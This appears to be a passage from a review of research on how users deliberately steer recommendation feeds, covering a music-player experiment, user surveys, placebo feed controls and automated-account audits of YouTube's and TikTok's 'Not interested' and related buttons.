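People can misremember or exaggerate what they do, so *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* also reports an experiment that observed behaviour directly. A recommender normally changes what people see as they react, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the songs or from the listener's plans. The experiment therefore used a music player that chose songs at random, whatever the listener did, and varied only what participants were told about the player.

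The researchers recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The songs came from a bank of 196 popular tracks in 16 genres.

Before the first session, the team told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everyone then used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, the team randomly divided the participants again into three groups. They told the first group nothing new, the second that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the third that it would now give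 more weight to how long they spent on each song.

The participants behaved differently across the six combinations, though someone who reacts only to the music should behave the same way in all of them. The table shows the average differences in the second session. A skip counts as fast if it came in a song's first five seconds.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Fast skips | Time per song |
|---|---|---|---|
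| Expecting recommendations, against not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | Roughly a fifth to a quarter shorter |
| Hint about likes, against no hint | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hint about listening time, against no hint | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |

People given the hint about likes pressed like or dislike on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people given the hint about listening time. A small difference in wording led people to rate about 1.8 times as many songs (the figure in the paper's abstract is 1.9).

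The team had expected people given the hint about listening time to exaggerate, staying longer on songs they wanted more of and leaving the others sooner. That would widen the spread of listening times without necessarily changing the average. The spread widened by about a fifth in this group and narrowed by about as much in the group given the hint about likes, but neither result was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people adjust their presses to match a hint, but only weak evidence that they adjust their listening.

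The promise of recommendations had a broader effect, as people who expected them also clicked about seven more times on the player's other controls, such as pause. They seem to have gone through songs quickly to give more feedback instead of listening to ones they liked. The promise hardly affected people who rarely give feedback. About 15% gave at most one like or dislike with or without it, but the share who gave more than 20 rose from 6% to 17%. The hint about likes did affect reluctant users, cutting the share who gave at most one like or dislike from 15% to 4%.

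Younger participants steered differently from older ones, but not consistently more. The promise of recommendations added 5.6 fast skips among those under 35 and 1.3 among the rest. It also added 4.7 like and dislike presses among people who often used music services and 1.5 among people who rarely did, which makes sense if frequent users care more about good recommendations.

Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who hears that the algorithm will track her likes may take this as a request to press like. The team answers that people given a hint about listening time pressed like less often, although the hint didn't mention likes. That answer isn't decisive, since a cooperative participant might drop one task to concentrate on another. If participants were steering, the hints should also have mattered most to those who expected recommendations,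 because only they had anything to gain, but the team found no clear sign of this. Either habits from Spotify or cooperation with the researchers could explain that result.

The effect of promising recommendations is harder to explain away, because each participant heard only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't say which actions counted. The promise may have made people more attentive in general, but even then their behaviour depended on what they thought would happen to the data, which violates the exogeneity assumption.

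The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra presses were false, because the team had no independent measure of what people thought of the songs. Someone who pressed "like" on twelve songs instead of six may have enjoyed all twelve and just made more effort to say so. The experiment also doesn't show how much people steer on a real app, where nobody tells them which signals count and they have to guess from what appears next.

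### How many people steer outside the laboratory

In the two surveys, nearly 60% and about 47% of respondents said they steer recommendations on their own apps. The first figure comes from Haupt and colleagues' TikTok survey of 100 people, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Most of the respondents were also over 30, which is old for TikTok users. The survey is probably best read as a source of examples and preliminary results, which is how Fedorova and colleagues describe their own survey of 100 people, although Haupt and colleagues call theirs large-scale.

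The 47% comes from the music study, whose final questionnaire asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% as definite steering, 28% as no steering and 25% as unclear. The standard deviation for the first group was 19 percentage points, which suggests that the results varied widely between sessions. The question's two examples of steering may have helped people remember their own or encouraged them to agree.

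The definition of steering matters at least as much as these errors. Of the TikTok users, 21% said they made sure to watch things they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and buttons such as "Not interested". Both are deliberate, but neither necessarily misleads the model. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which surveyed 591 people about Netflix and TikTok, similarly counted users as strategic if they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to get more or less of something, which is the intended use of those buttons. The share of people who send signals contrary to their tastes must be smaller than the share who steer, and neither survey measures it.

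People also don't report their own behaviour reliably. In the music study, 53% said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted between sessions. But among those who didn't say so, the hint about likes still added about two presses, and the hint about listening time still removed more than three. Some steering may be so habitual that people don't notice it, and a survey would miss it. Surveys can also overcount steering, since some participants who had received neither a hint nor a promise of recommendations reported a change, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

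### What a naive model would learn from one listener

One participant in the music study hated a Blink-182 song but pressed thumbs-up to hear similar bands, because they loved the band and punk in general. If a recommender had learned from this session and treated every thumbs-up as a sign that the listener enjoyed the song, it would have correctly inferred that they enjoy punk but wrongly inferred that they enjoy this song.

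A second participant, who was not "really crazy about" Blink-182, pressed thumbs-up on one of their songs, hoping to move the recommendations towards rock. The press would be recorded in the same way as the first participant's, but here the model would also overestimate how much the participant liked the band.

Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose 30% of listeners enjoy the song, and 40% of those who enjoy it press thumbs-up. A naive model assumes that only 1% of the others press it, by accident. It therefore calculates that someone who pressed enjoys the song with a probability of

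$$\frac{0.30\times0.40}{0.30\times0.40+0.70\times0.01}\approx0.94$$

If 10% of the others actually press it because they want more of the genre, the correct figure is 0.12 divided by 0.19, or about 63%. The mistake does little harm while the model uses the press only to find other punk bands for the same person. It does more harm if the model plays her the same song again, or learns from her press that other punk fans enjoy the song.

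Listening times would mislead the model as well. Because the team assigned people at random, those who expected recommendations should have had the same tastes on average as those who didn't, yet they left songs sooner. A model that learns from listening time would infer that they enjoyed the music less, while one that counts thumbs would infer that they had stronger opinions. A company comparing two algorithms could make a similar mistake if it takes more likes as proof that people prefer the new version, when they may be working harder to correct it.

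*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment with a platform's content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people responded to the campaign, and the platform became more engaging, an unintended effect that lasted after the campaign ended. As in the Blink-182 case, the model treated behaviour with a special cause as evidence of lasting taste, although here the users weren't steering.

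### Folk theories about how feeds learn

A folk theory is a user's own informal explanation of how a feed works. Ten years ago many people had none because they didn't know that an algorithm was choosing which posts they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied Facebook users at that time in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. The title quotes someone who had taken the absence of a friend's posts as a sign about the friendship. The people in more recent studies mostly know that their behaviour affects the feed but are unsure how.

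Some of their theories are right but incomplete. Many of the people Li and colleagues interviewed believed that swiping past a post quickly counts against it, and Kaplan and colleagues found, using automated TikTok accounts, that skipping does reduce videos on the skipped topic. One TikTok user surveyed by Haupt and colleagues had always skipped a particular annoying creator and suspected that "now it thinks I don't want any videos on the topic". Nobody checked this, but a model could plausibly overgeneralize from skips in this way.

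Other user theories have less evidence to support them. One of the 34 interviewees talked loudly about subjects near his phone so that the app would hear and recommend them, and a respondent in the TikTok survey did the same. Neither study tested whether this works.

Haupt and colleagues also asked people what they would watch if they wanted TikTok to show them more sport. Most chose a beard-cutting video in one scenario and a weight-loss video in another. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by stereotypes about what men and women watch. This strategy might work, since a recommender that compares users could well link beard-cutting to sport, but it would also record an interest in beards for someone who only wanted to see more sport.

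People may not notice the more direct controls, or may see no point in them. Xiaohongshu lets users choose topics and edit the list later, but the interviewees who had chosen topics either hadn't noticed the editing option or thought it unnecessary. Knowing how the system works doesn't necessarily help. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), a study built around a prototype of new feed controls, nine participants said they manipulated their engagement to "train" recommenders, and four avoided interacting to leave no traces. One of them said that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control".

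### Controls that do nothing

If a setting has a vague or delayed effect, users may not be able to tell whether it does anything. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. For some people, it put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

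Researchers call such a setting a placebo, by analogy with medicine. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 Americans drawn at random from a national list of addresses. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with no slider, a working slider or a fake one. The fake slider raised satisfaction, but by much less than in 2018. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

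Hsu and colleagues designed the experiment to separate four explanations. If people enjoy clicking on something and seeing a change, any change should please them. If they value having the option, the slider should please even those who never touch it. If random order makes a feed better by bringing up unexpected posts, people should also like a shuffled feed without a slider. The fourth explanation is that people expect the slider to improve the feed and therefore see an improvement. Satisfaction rose only among those who used the slider, as this last explanation predicts. But participants chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

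The smaller effect is more credible because the newer study had a nationally representative sample and accounted for side effects of shuffling the feed. A smaller effect makes it less likely that a company could keep people happy for long with buttons that do nothing. Neither study shows that the buttons on any real platform are placebos.

Even if the placebo effect is weak, users can have trouble telling whether a control works, because their folk theories can explain away its failure. Li and colleagues interviewed a user who had noticed that "Not interested" removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones, and that it took several presses to make much difference. She concluded that the platform was "testing you", reducing the topic slightly to see whether she noticed and then reducing it further if she kept pressing. She may be right about Xiaohongshu or Douyin, but she could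 believe the same theory if the button did nothing, since she could always conclude that she hadn't pressed it enough.

The same difficulty affects tests of new controls. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built PILOT, a set of controls for people to use while browsing Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Their user study suggests that PILOT increases people's sense of agency and makes them think more critically. Those are worthwhile results for controls that change the feed, but a sense of agency doesn't measure how closely the change matched what the user asked for.

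## Audits with automated accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Users cannot easily judge a feed control from experience, because they see only the feed they get after using it, not the one they would have seen otherwise. Researchers can compare the two by running many automated test accounts at once, also called sock puppets. Each account watches, skips and presses buttons according to a script, while the researchers record what appears in its feed.

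An audit of feedback controls usually begins by having each account watch a batch of videos on one topic to establish an interest in it. The researchers then use some accounts to test ways of removing the topic from the feed, with one method per account, while control accounts do nothing or keep watching. They count how many videos on the topic each account still gets. The control accounts are needed because a feed can change on its own. For example, the topic may become more popular that week, or the recommender may still be adjusting to what the account has watched.

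Small choices in the script can affect the results. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the accounts wait a day after watching their first 25 videos to give the recommender time to respond. They skip unwanted videos after one or two seconds, because TikTok might flag an instant skip as bot activity and treat a longer view as a sign of interest.

### Clearing a topic from YouTube's home page

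Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 140 accounts on YouTube for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), and all but one ran successfully. They collected the data in August 2022, so the results describe an older version of the site. Their topics were the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the American political left and the American political right.

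Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and then repeated one of seven strategies 40 times. Five accounts ran each combination of strategy and topic. Accounts with different strategies used the same lists of videos and ran at the same time, so their results are comparable. The team recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page before the viewing, after it, and after the 40 repetitions.

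Watching raised the topic's share of the home page from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for antitheism, with the other two topics in between. No topic ever filled half of the page. The table shows how each strategy then changed the topic's share. Liu and colleagues averaged the changes across the four topics, and the final shares are simple averages of their figures for each topic.

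| What the account did 40 times | Average change in the topic's share | Average share at the end | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | 3.5% | 4 |
| Delete the latest video from the watch history | −77% | 7% | 3 |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 18% | 4 |
| Dislike a video it had watched | −45% | 14.5% | 2 |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | 16% | 2 |
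| Open a recommended video and dislike it | −30% | 20% | 2 |
| Only refresh the home page | +32% | 34% | 0 |

The control accounts, which only refreshed the page, ended up with more of the topic than before, although the rise wasn't statistically significant. The other strategies therefore look slightly better when compared with the control accounts than in their own before-and-after figures. The accounts that pressed "Not interested" finished with about a tenth of the control accounts' share.

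Forty deletions should have removed nearly all of an account's watch history, and they brought the average share of recommendations on the account's topic back to 7%, its level before the accounts watched anything. Pressing "Not interested" brought it below 7%. The antitheism accounts were an exception. After they deleted their history, 24% of their recommendations were still on the topic, about twice their starting level.

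"Don't recommend channel" stopped nearly all recommendations from channels that the account had rejected, but YouTube kept recommending other channels on the same topic, so blocking one channel at a time can't remove the topic. After the viewing phase, 26% of the home-page recommendations in the political-left accounts came from left-wing channels they had never watched, and only 2% came from left-wing channels they had watched. "Not interested" also removed most videos from similar channels on which the account had never used the button, so YouTube evidently applied it to more than the single video.

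Opening a recommended video to dislike it was the least effective of the active strategies. The accounts didn't stay to watch, but YouTube may still have counted the click in the video's favour.

These percentages are based on only 50 recommendations for each combination of strategy and topic at each stage, so a single video accounts for two percentage points. When accounts disliked the alt-right videos they had watched, the topic's share fell from 20% to 4%, and even that drop was not statistically significant. The strategies in the middle of the table could easily change order if the experiment were repeated. The advantage of "Not interested" over the channel button is more certain, because "Not interested" ended with a smaller share in all four topics.

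The team also labelled whole channels instead of individual videos, so a music clip from an alt-right channel counted as alt-right, while a science channel's occasional attack on religion probably didn't count as antitheism.

### Recommendations beside a playing video

YouTube also recommends videos next to the one that is playing, and none of the strategies significantly changed these recommendations. "Not interested" reduced the topic's share there by an average of 9%, compared with 2% for doing nothing. The team always collected these recommendations beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic.

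That choice probably explains the result. Liu and colleagues contrast it with a 2021 audit by Tomlein and colleagues, whose accounts did get fewer conspiracy videos beside the player after watching a series of debunking videos. But Tomlein's team took the first measurement beside a video promoting the conspiracy theory and the second beside one debunking it. Together, the two audits suggest that these recommendations depend mostly on the current video. If the woman who is tired of illness videos opens one more, she can expect others beside it, whichever buttons she has pressed on the home page.

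### What YouTube users knew about the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They kept the 274 who passed every attention check and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's US adult users. The usage figures for a control cover only people who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations. The effectiveness ratings, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 5 ("completely effective"), come only from those who had also tried it.

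| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

So 44% did not know about the button that worked best in the audit, and the people who had used it rated it below the channel button. They may have rated it lower because a user can easily check whether a blocked channel has gone, but can't tell which videos "Not interested" has removed. Some users may also have been annoyed by only one creator. The channel button solved that problem, but the audit counted every other channel on the topic as a failure. The audit's accounts also had up to 40 opportunities to press the button in one session, and someone who presses it once or twice might find it disappointing.

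### Diluting a topic by watching something else

Before researchers tested the buttons, they mostly tried to change feeds by watching different videos. Tomlein's accounts watched debunking videos to reduce the conspiracy theories in their feeds. In a 2023 audit by Haroon and colleagues, accounts with politically one-sided feeds watched many videos from the other side, and their feeds ended up split about equally between the two. Liu and colleagues note that watching other videos never removed all of the unwanted content.

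The study's own accounts that watched neutral news got a similar result. The old topic's average share of the home page fell from 26% to 16%. The share fell for every topic, but the decline was statistically significant only for the political left and right. Part of the decline may be displacement, since news videos take up some of the ten places on the page. Watching neutral news does not itself indicate that the viewer has rejected the old topic.

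Dilution is also slow. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an account needs at least ten minutes of viewing to change its recommendations noticeably, while pressing a button takes seconds. Dilution makes sense for people who want to watch something else. But a person who plays news only to push out another topic is giving intentional implicit feedback, and may end up with a feed full of news that she doesn't want either.

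### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's mobile app because earlier audits had mostly used the website, which gets only about a third of the traffic and until recently lacked many of the app's features. They chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and other text, and its labels matched those of human raters at least about 94% of the time. But it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true cooking figures are somewhat higher than the reported ones.

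Their main innovation was to clone accounts. They recorded the messages that the app sends to TikTok when an account watches or skips a video, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had the same viewing history. If one clone skips cooking videos and another marks them "Not interested", the difference between their feeds can't come from what they watched earlier. The Google engineers who compared a model's responses to nearly identical histories had used the same logic, but they had access to the model, whereas cloning allows a similar comparison without it.

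To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and compared them with three blank accounts. They requested the next 200 videos without reporting any viewing to TikTok, so that the measurement wouldn't affect the feed. The clones got far more cooking videos than the blank accounts did, and they showed no statistically significant difference from the original. Cloning copies viewing in the main feed, but not searches or videos watched from search results.

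TikTok's feed adapted quickly to the topic an account watched. For each topic, an account watched 25 videos from search results and then went through 200 in the main feed, finishing those on the topic and skipping the rest. The cooking account got 89 cooking videos in that feed, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The counts were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

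### Skipping and "Not interested" compared

The researchers first ran a small test with six clones of an account that had an interest in cooking. Each clone went through another 200 videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two marked the cooking videos "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped everything, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share in two accounts with no interest in cooking.

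The button therefore worked well here with only a few presses. The accounts marked every cooking video they recognised, so 4.75% of 200 videos comes to nine or ten presses each. That is still a very high rate for a human. Most Kuaishou users who gave any negative feedback did so on no more than 1 video in 1,000, while these accounts did so on almost 1 in 20.

The accounts watched each video before marking it "Not interested", so TikTok received a sign of interest followed by a rejection, and the rejection outweighed the viewing. A person who presses the button at once might get a stronger effect, though Kaplan and colleagues didn't test that. They compared accounts that watched a video and then pressed the button with accounts that skipped it without watching, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the button.

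Skipping nearly halved the amount of cooking in the feed, but an account that had skipped every cooking video was still shown cooking in about one in six videos. A user who saw this could easily conclude that TikTok was ignoring her. Kaplan and colleagues similarly note that the control features in general can produce a statistically significant change that still falls short of what users expect.

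The 84% reduction from "Not interested" on TikTok and the 88% reduction on YouTube are different measurements. The TikTok figure compares accounts that rejected the topic with accounts that kept watching it, over all 200 videos. The YouTube figure compares the same accounts before and after they used the button.

The main experiment repeated the test five times for each of the three topics, with new accounts each time. Both skipping videos and pressing "Not interested" made the topic less common over 200 videos. "Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other five runs, the two methods did not differ significantly. So a user who tried both could reasonably find the button no better than skipping, even though it usually is.

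*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), another TikTok audit, suggests that skipping videos for a short time may have no effect. Its accounts liked videos on a chosen topic for at least 100 videos, then skipped the next 50. Videos about pets and sport kept appearing at about the same rate. In an account that had liked sad videos about mental health, relevant videos rose from twice to three times the level in a comparison account by the end of the experiment. Each experiment used only one account, so these results could be flukes, but they are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose accounts skipped four times as many videos.

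### When a rejected topic comes back

Kaplan and colleagues then tested what happens when an account changes its behaviour again. Each run had two accounts that had skipped the topic and two that had marked it "Not interested". One account from each pair carried on for another 200 videos, and the other went back to watching the topic. The researchers called it a relapse if the returning account got significantly more videos on the topic than its partner.

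| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

An account could count as relapsed without the topic taking over its feed again. The researchers used a strict statistical test, at the 99% confidence level. If the account that kept rejecting the topic got 10 such videos out of 200, its partner would have needed 25 to count as a relapse, still far below the 89 cooking videos in the first phase. The topic did dominate some accounts' feeds again, but the table doesn't distinguish these from milder cases.

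The lower numbers in the right-hand column might mean that pressing "Not interested" affects TikTok's recommendations for longer than skipping does. They might also mean that the accounts had less chance to relapse, because an account can resume watching a topic only if the feed shows videos about it, and "Not interested" had already removed most of them. Kaplan and colleagues limited each phase to 200 videos partly because rejecting more might have left none on the topic to watch in the last phase. The same explanation could account for the few relapses in sports betting, which was already rare in ordinary feeds and is restricted by TikTok's rules on gambling content.

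The relapsing accounts had started watching videos on the rejected topics again, but reports of the study did not make this clear. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' own university, opened by saying that rejected topics may return within minutes after a user stops pressing the button, and mentioned the renewed watching only further down. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reported that the algorithm gradually relapses unless a user keeps giving the same feedback. Even the paper's abstract refers to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest", although the main text describes the change correctly.

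The experiment showed that renewed viewing can outweigh earlier rejections, although this effect did not appear in ten of the fifteen runs with "Not interested". No account stopped pressing the button and then ignored the topic, so the results don't show that a rejected topic comes back by itself, or that users have to press the button forever to keep it away.

### Whether relapse is a failure

If a press is evidence about a user's taste, then many of these relapses look like correct learning. The accounts watched every video they recognised as being on the topic. A person who did that after a month without cooking videos would probably have regained her interest, and would be annoyed if the feed did not reflect it. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should carry more authority than what people deliberately ask for today, but in this experiment the behaviour was more recent than the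 request, so an argument based on recency supports the recommender.

If pressing the button is an instruction, the relapses are failures, because nobody withdrew the instruction. Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the study, takes roughly this view. He told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it says is a "dark pattern", meaning a misleading design, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. It is less clear than he suggests that TikTok's button fits that description. TikTok promises to limit the rejected content, which it did in these tests, but doesn't say whether the limit should last if the user watches such content again.

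How a recommender should respond when someone returns to videos they had rejected should probably depend on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues chose the word "relapse" because they had in mind someone who returns to a habit after trying to curb it. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling marks betting videos "Not interested" for a week, then watches several on a bad evening. Kleinberg and colleagues would attribute the button presses to his deliberate system 2 and the viewing to his impulsive system 1. The viewing is then no sign that he has changed his mind, and a recommender that responds by showing him more betting videos makes his problem worse. But it would log the same pattern for someone who had rejected cooking videos and then became interested in cooking again.

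Wrongly restoring betting videos could also do far more harm than wrongly suppressing cooking videos. This is a good reason to make an explicit rejection of betting harder to override than a rejection of cooking, or to ask the user before restoring betting videos.

Two more kinds of account would make the experiment more informative. Accounts that stopped pressing and watched only other subjects would show whether a topic returns without encouragement. Accounts that had never rejected the topic, but started watching it when the relapsing accounts did, would provide a comparison. If the topic filled their feeds no faster, the relapsing accounts' earlier presses would not have slowed its return.

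### How poorly TikTok audits reproduce

Audit results may become outdated because the company can change its system at any time. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how long such results last by repeating earlier audits of what personalises TikTok's feed, mainly from a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues. The team collected its data in January and February 2025, and the project took about nine person-months.

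Much of the difficulty came from problems in the earlier studies. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video in some tests. In some tests, accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others, which could have trained the recommender toward the opposite of what the researchers intended.

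TikTok caused other problems. It had changed the structure of its web pages, and changed it again several times during the audit. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another fifteen afterwards. It banned accounts so quickly in Italy that the team couldn't run the audit there.

When the tests did run, several of the original findings failed to hold:

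| Question | Earlier audits | Repeat in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which action personalises the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, especially watching it four times over |
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |

Mosnar and colleagues can't tell how much of this reflects changes in the algorithm and how much comes from different videos or better methods. The last row matters for any audit with few accounts, because if identical behaviour produces feeds with so little in common, two accounts that behave differently will also get different feeds for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. This affects audits of feedback buttons less than the figures suggest, because they count videos on a topic, and two feeds can contain equally many cooking videos without sharing any. Kaplan and colleagues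 also confirmed that their clones got similar amounts of videos on a topic.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Mosnar and colleagues measured the proportion of hashtags that two feeds shared, accounts in different countries overlapped far less than accounts within the United States. The gap was smaller when they counted two videos as similar if any hashtag matched, even partly. By that measure, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

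After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The viewing records were almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The recommender may therefore never have received those signals, in which case the audit didn't measure how it responds to them. Mosnar and colleagues didn't test "Not interested", and Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the app. Still, an auditor who finds that a button has no effect should first check that the platform recorded the press.

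The length of an audit also matters. For accounts that liked videos on their assigned interests, the share of such videos fell at first and rose sharply only after about 1,000 videos. If the likes didn't register, something else must have caused that pattern. Either way, an audit that stopped after 200 videos would have reached a different conclusion about those accounts.

### From test accounts to people

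The test accounts behaved much more consistently than people do. On TikTok, each had one interest, rejected it at every opportunity for 200 videos, and developed no new one. A person would probably find and watch something else she liked, which might push out the old topic faster. She would also miss some chances to press the button, or watch an unwanted video to the end out of curiosity, which would slow the topic's removal. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that users will see effects of the same size, and say their results don't contradict people who found the button useless.

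Some differences between accounts may come from TikTok's own experiments. According to a sealed document reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure the effect on engagement. If TikTok also tests changes to its recommender on random groups, two test accounts might get different versions of it. Cloning copies an account's viewing history but presumably not its test group. With five runs per topic, a few accounts in an unusual group could change the tally of relapses.

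The audits also cover only a few controls at particular times. They leave out, for example, TikTok's Manage Topics and keyword filters and Facebook's written requests. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student who reviewed the controls on five platforms popular with teenagers, concluded in November 2026 that there is "little understanding" of how these tools alter feeds, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*.

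The audits show that using "Not interested" consistently could greatly reduce a topic in an account's recommendations on both platforms. Mozilla's experiment with real YouTube users is a necessary complement because the audits can't show how much the button helps someone who presses it now and then while watching whatever she likes.

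## A field experiment with YouTube users, and why its numbers differ

In December 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began testing YouTube's controls with people who were using the site for their own purposes. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, reported that even the best control prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. "Not interested" was the least effective, at 11%, although it was the most effective control in the audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick, at 88%. Both figures can be right because they measure the effects of quite different behaviour.

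### One button, six groups

Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. It randomly assigned everyone who joined the experiment to one of six groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth, the button was a placebo, and the sixth had no added button.

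The placebo group served the same purpose as the control accounts in an audit. Its members picked out videos they didn't want, as the other participants did, but YouTube never received their feedback.

According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022, excluding bots and some very unusual users. Only 6,147 of them rejected a video, or about 1,200 in each of the five groups with a button. They rejected 30,314 videos, about five each.

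### What the researchers counted

The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended to the same person afterwards. Suppose someone rejected a video that cast doubt on vaccines, and then got a cat video, a music video and another anti-vaccine video. That makes three pairs, and the last is a "bad recommendation" because the two videos are too similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* compares the groups by the share of their pairs that were bad.

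Similarity was hard to judge, because two videos about different games look alike to someone who doesn't play games but not to a fan. Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter labelled 44,434 pairs using a written policy that covered, for example, similar subjects and similar political opinions. A language model trained on their labels then classified the rest of the 163 million pairs, using the videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts and whether they came from the same channel. Based on the model's output, an estimated 2.3% or so of pairs in the placebo group were bad. Mozilla found that the model wasn't quite accurate enough to detect the subtle differences between groups, so the main comparison relies on the students' labels.

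| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad pairs among those compared | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The middle column comes from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), which wrongly describes the 39% as a share of participants. The figure isn't a share of anyone's feed either. For most of the labelling period, the researchers chose pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity, so bad pairs appeared far more often than in a random sample. The organisation's web summary, also titled *Does this button work?*, therefore says the results cover "high-risk" pairs.

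If the percentages in the last column also hold for ordinary recommendations, then out of every 1,000 pairs, 23 would be bad with no signal, about 20 after "Not interested" and about 13 after "Don't recommend channel". This is far from certain, because the choice of pairs could distort the percentages in either direction. A rate of 2.3% in the feed would become 39% in the sample if the researchers were roughly 27 times as likely to pick a bad pair as any other pair. A rate of 22% in the sample would then correspond to 1.0% in the feed, a reduction of 55% instead of 43%. But choosing pairs that looked similar probably also brought in many from the same channel. "Don't recommend channel" should be best at removing those, so the sample would make the button look more effective than it is.

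The 2.3% also understates how often a frequent user of the button would be annoyed. Each new recommendation forms a pair with every video she has already rejected. If she has rejected ten videos on different subjects, as many as 23% of her recommendations could resemble one of them.

### Channels, pages and weeks

"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest control to check, because its label describes a definite result. After a rejection, about 0.4% of recommendations in the placebo group came from the rejected channel, compared with about 0.1% in the group that sent the channel signal. So the button removed about three quarters of these recommendations, when a reliable block would have removed them all. Some got through even in the first week. Some people may have found the channel again through a search and watched it, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

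The channel signal was also the most effective of the four against similar videos from other channels, which is odd because the button supposedly blocks only one channel. YouTube may treat pressing it as a sign that the user dislikes more than that channel. Or people who see less of a channel may click on fewer videos of that type, and YouTube gradually revises its estimate of their interests. Blocking alone seems too weak to produce the 43%, since 0.4% is only about a sixth of the 2.3% base rate.

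All the controls worked slightly better on the home page than in the sidebar beside a playing video. According to the researchers, the video someone is watching already indicates much of what she wants, so YouTube gives her past feedback less weight.

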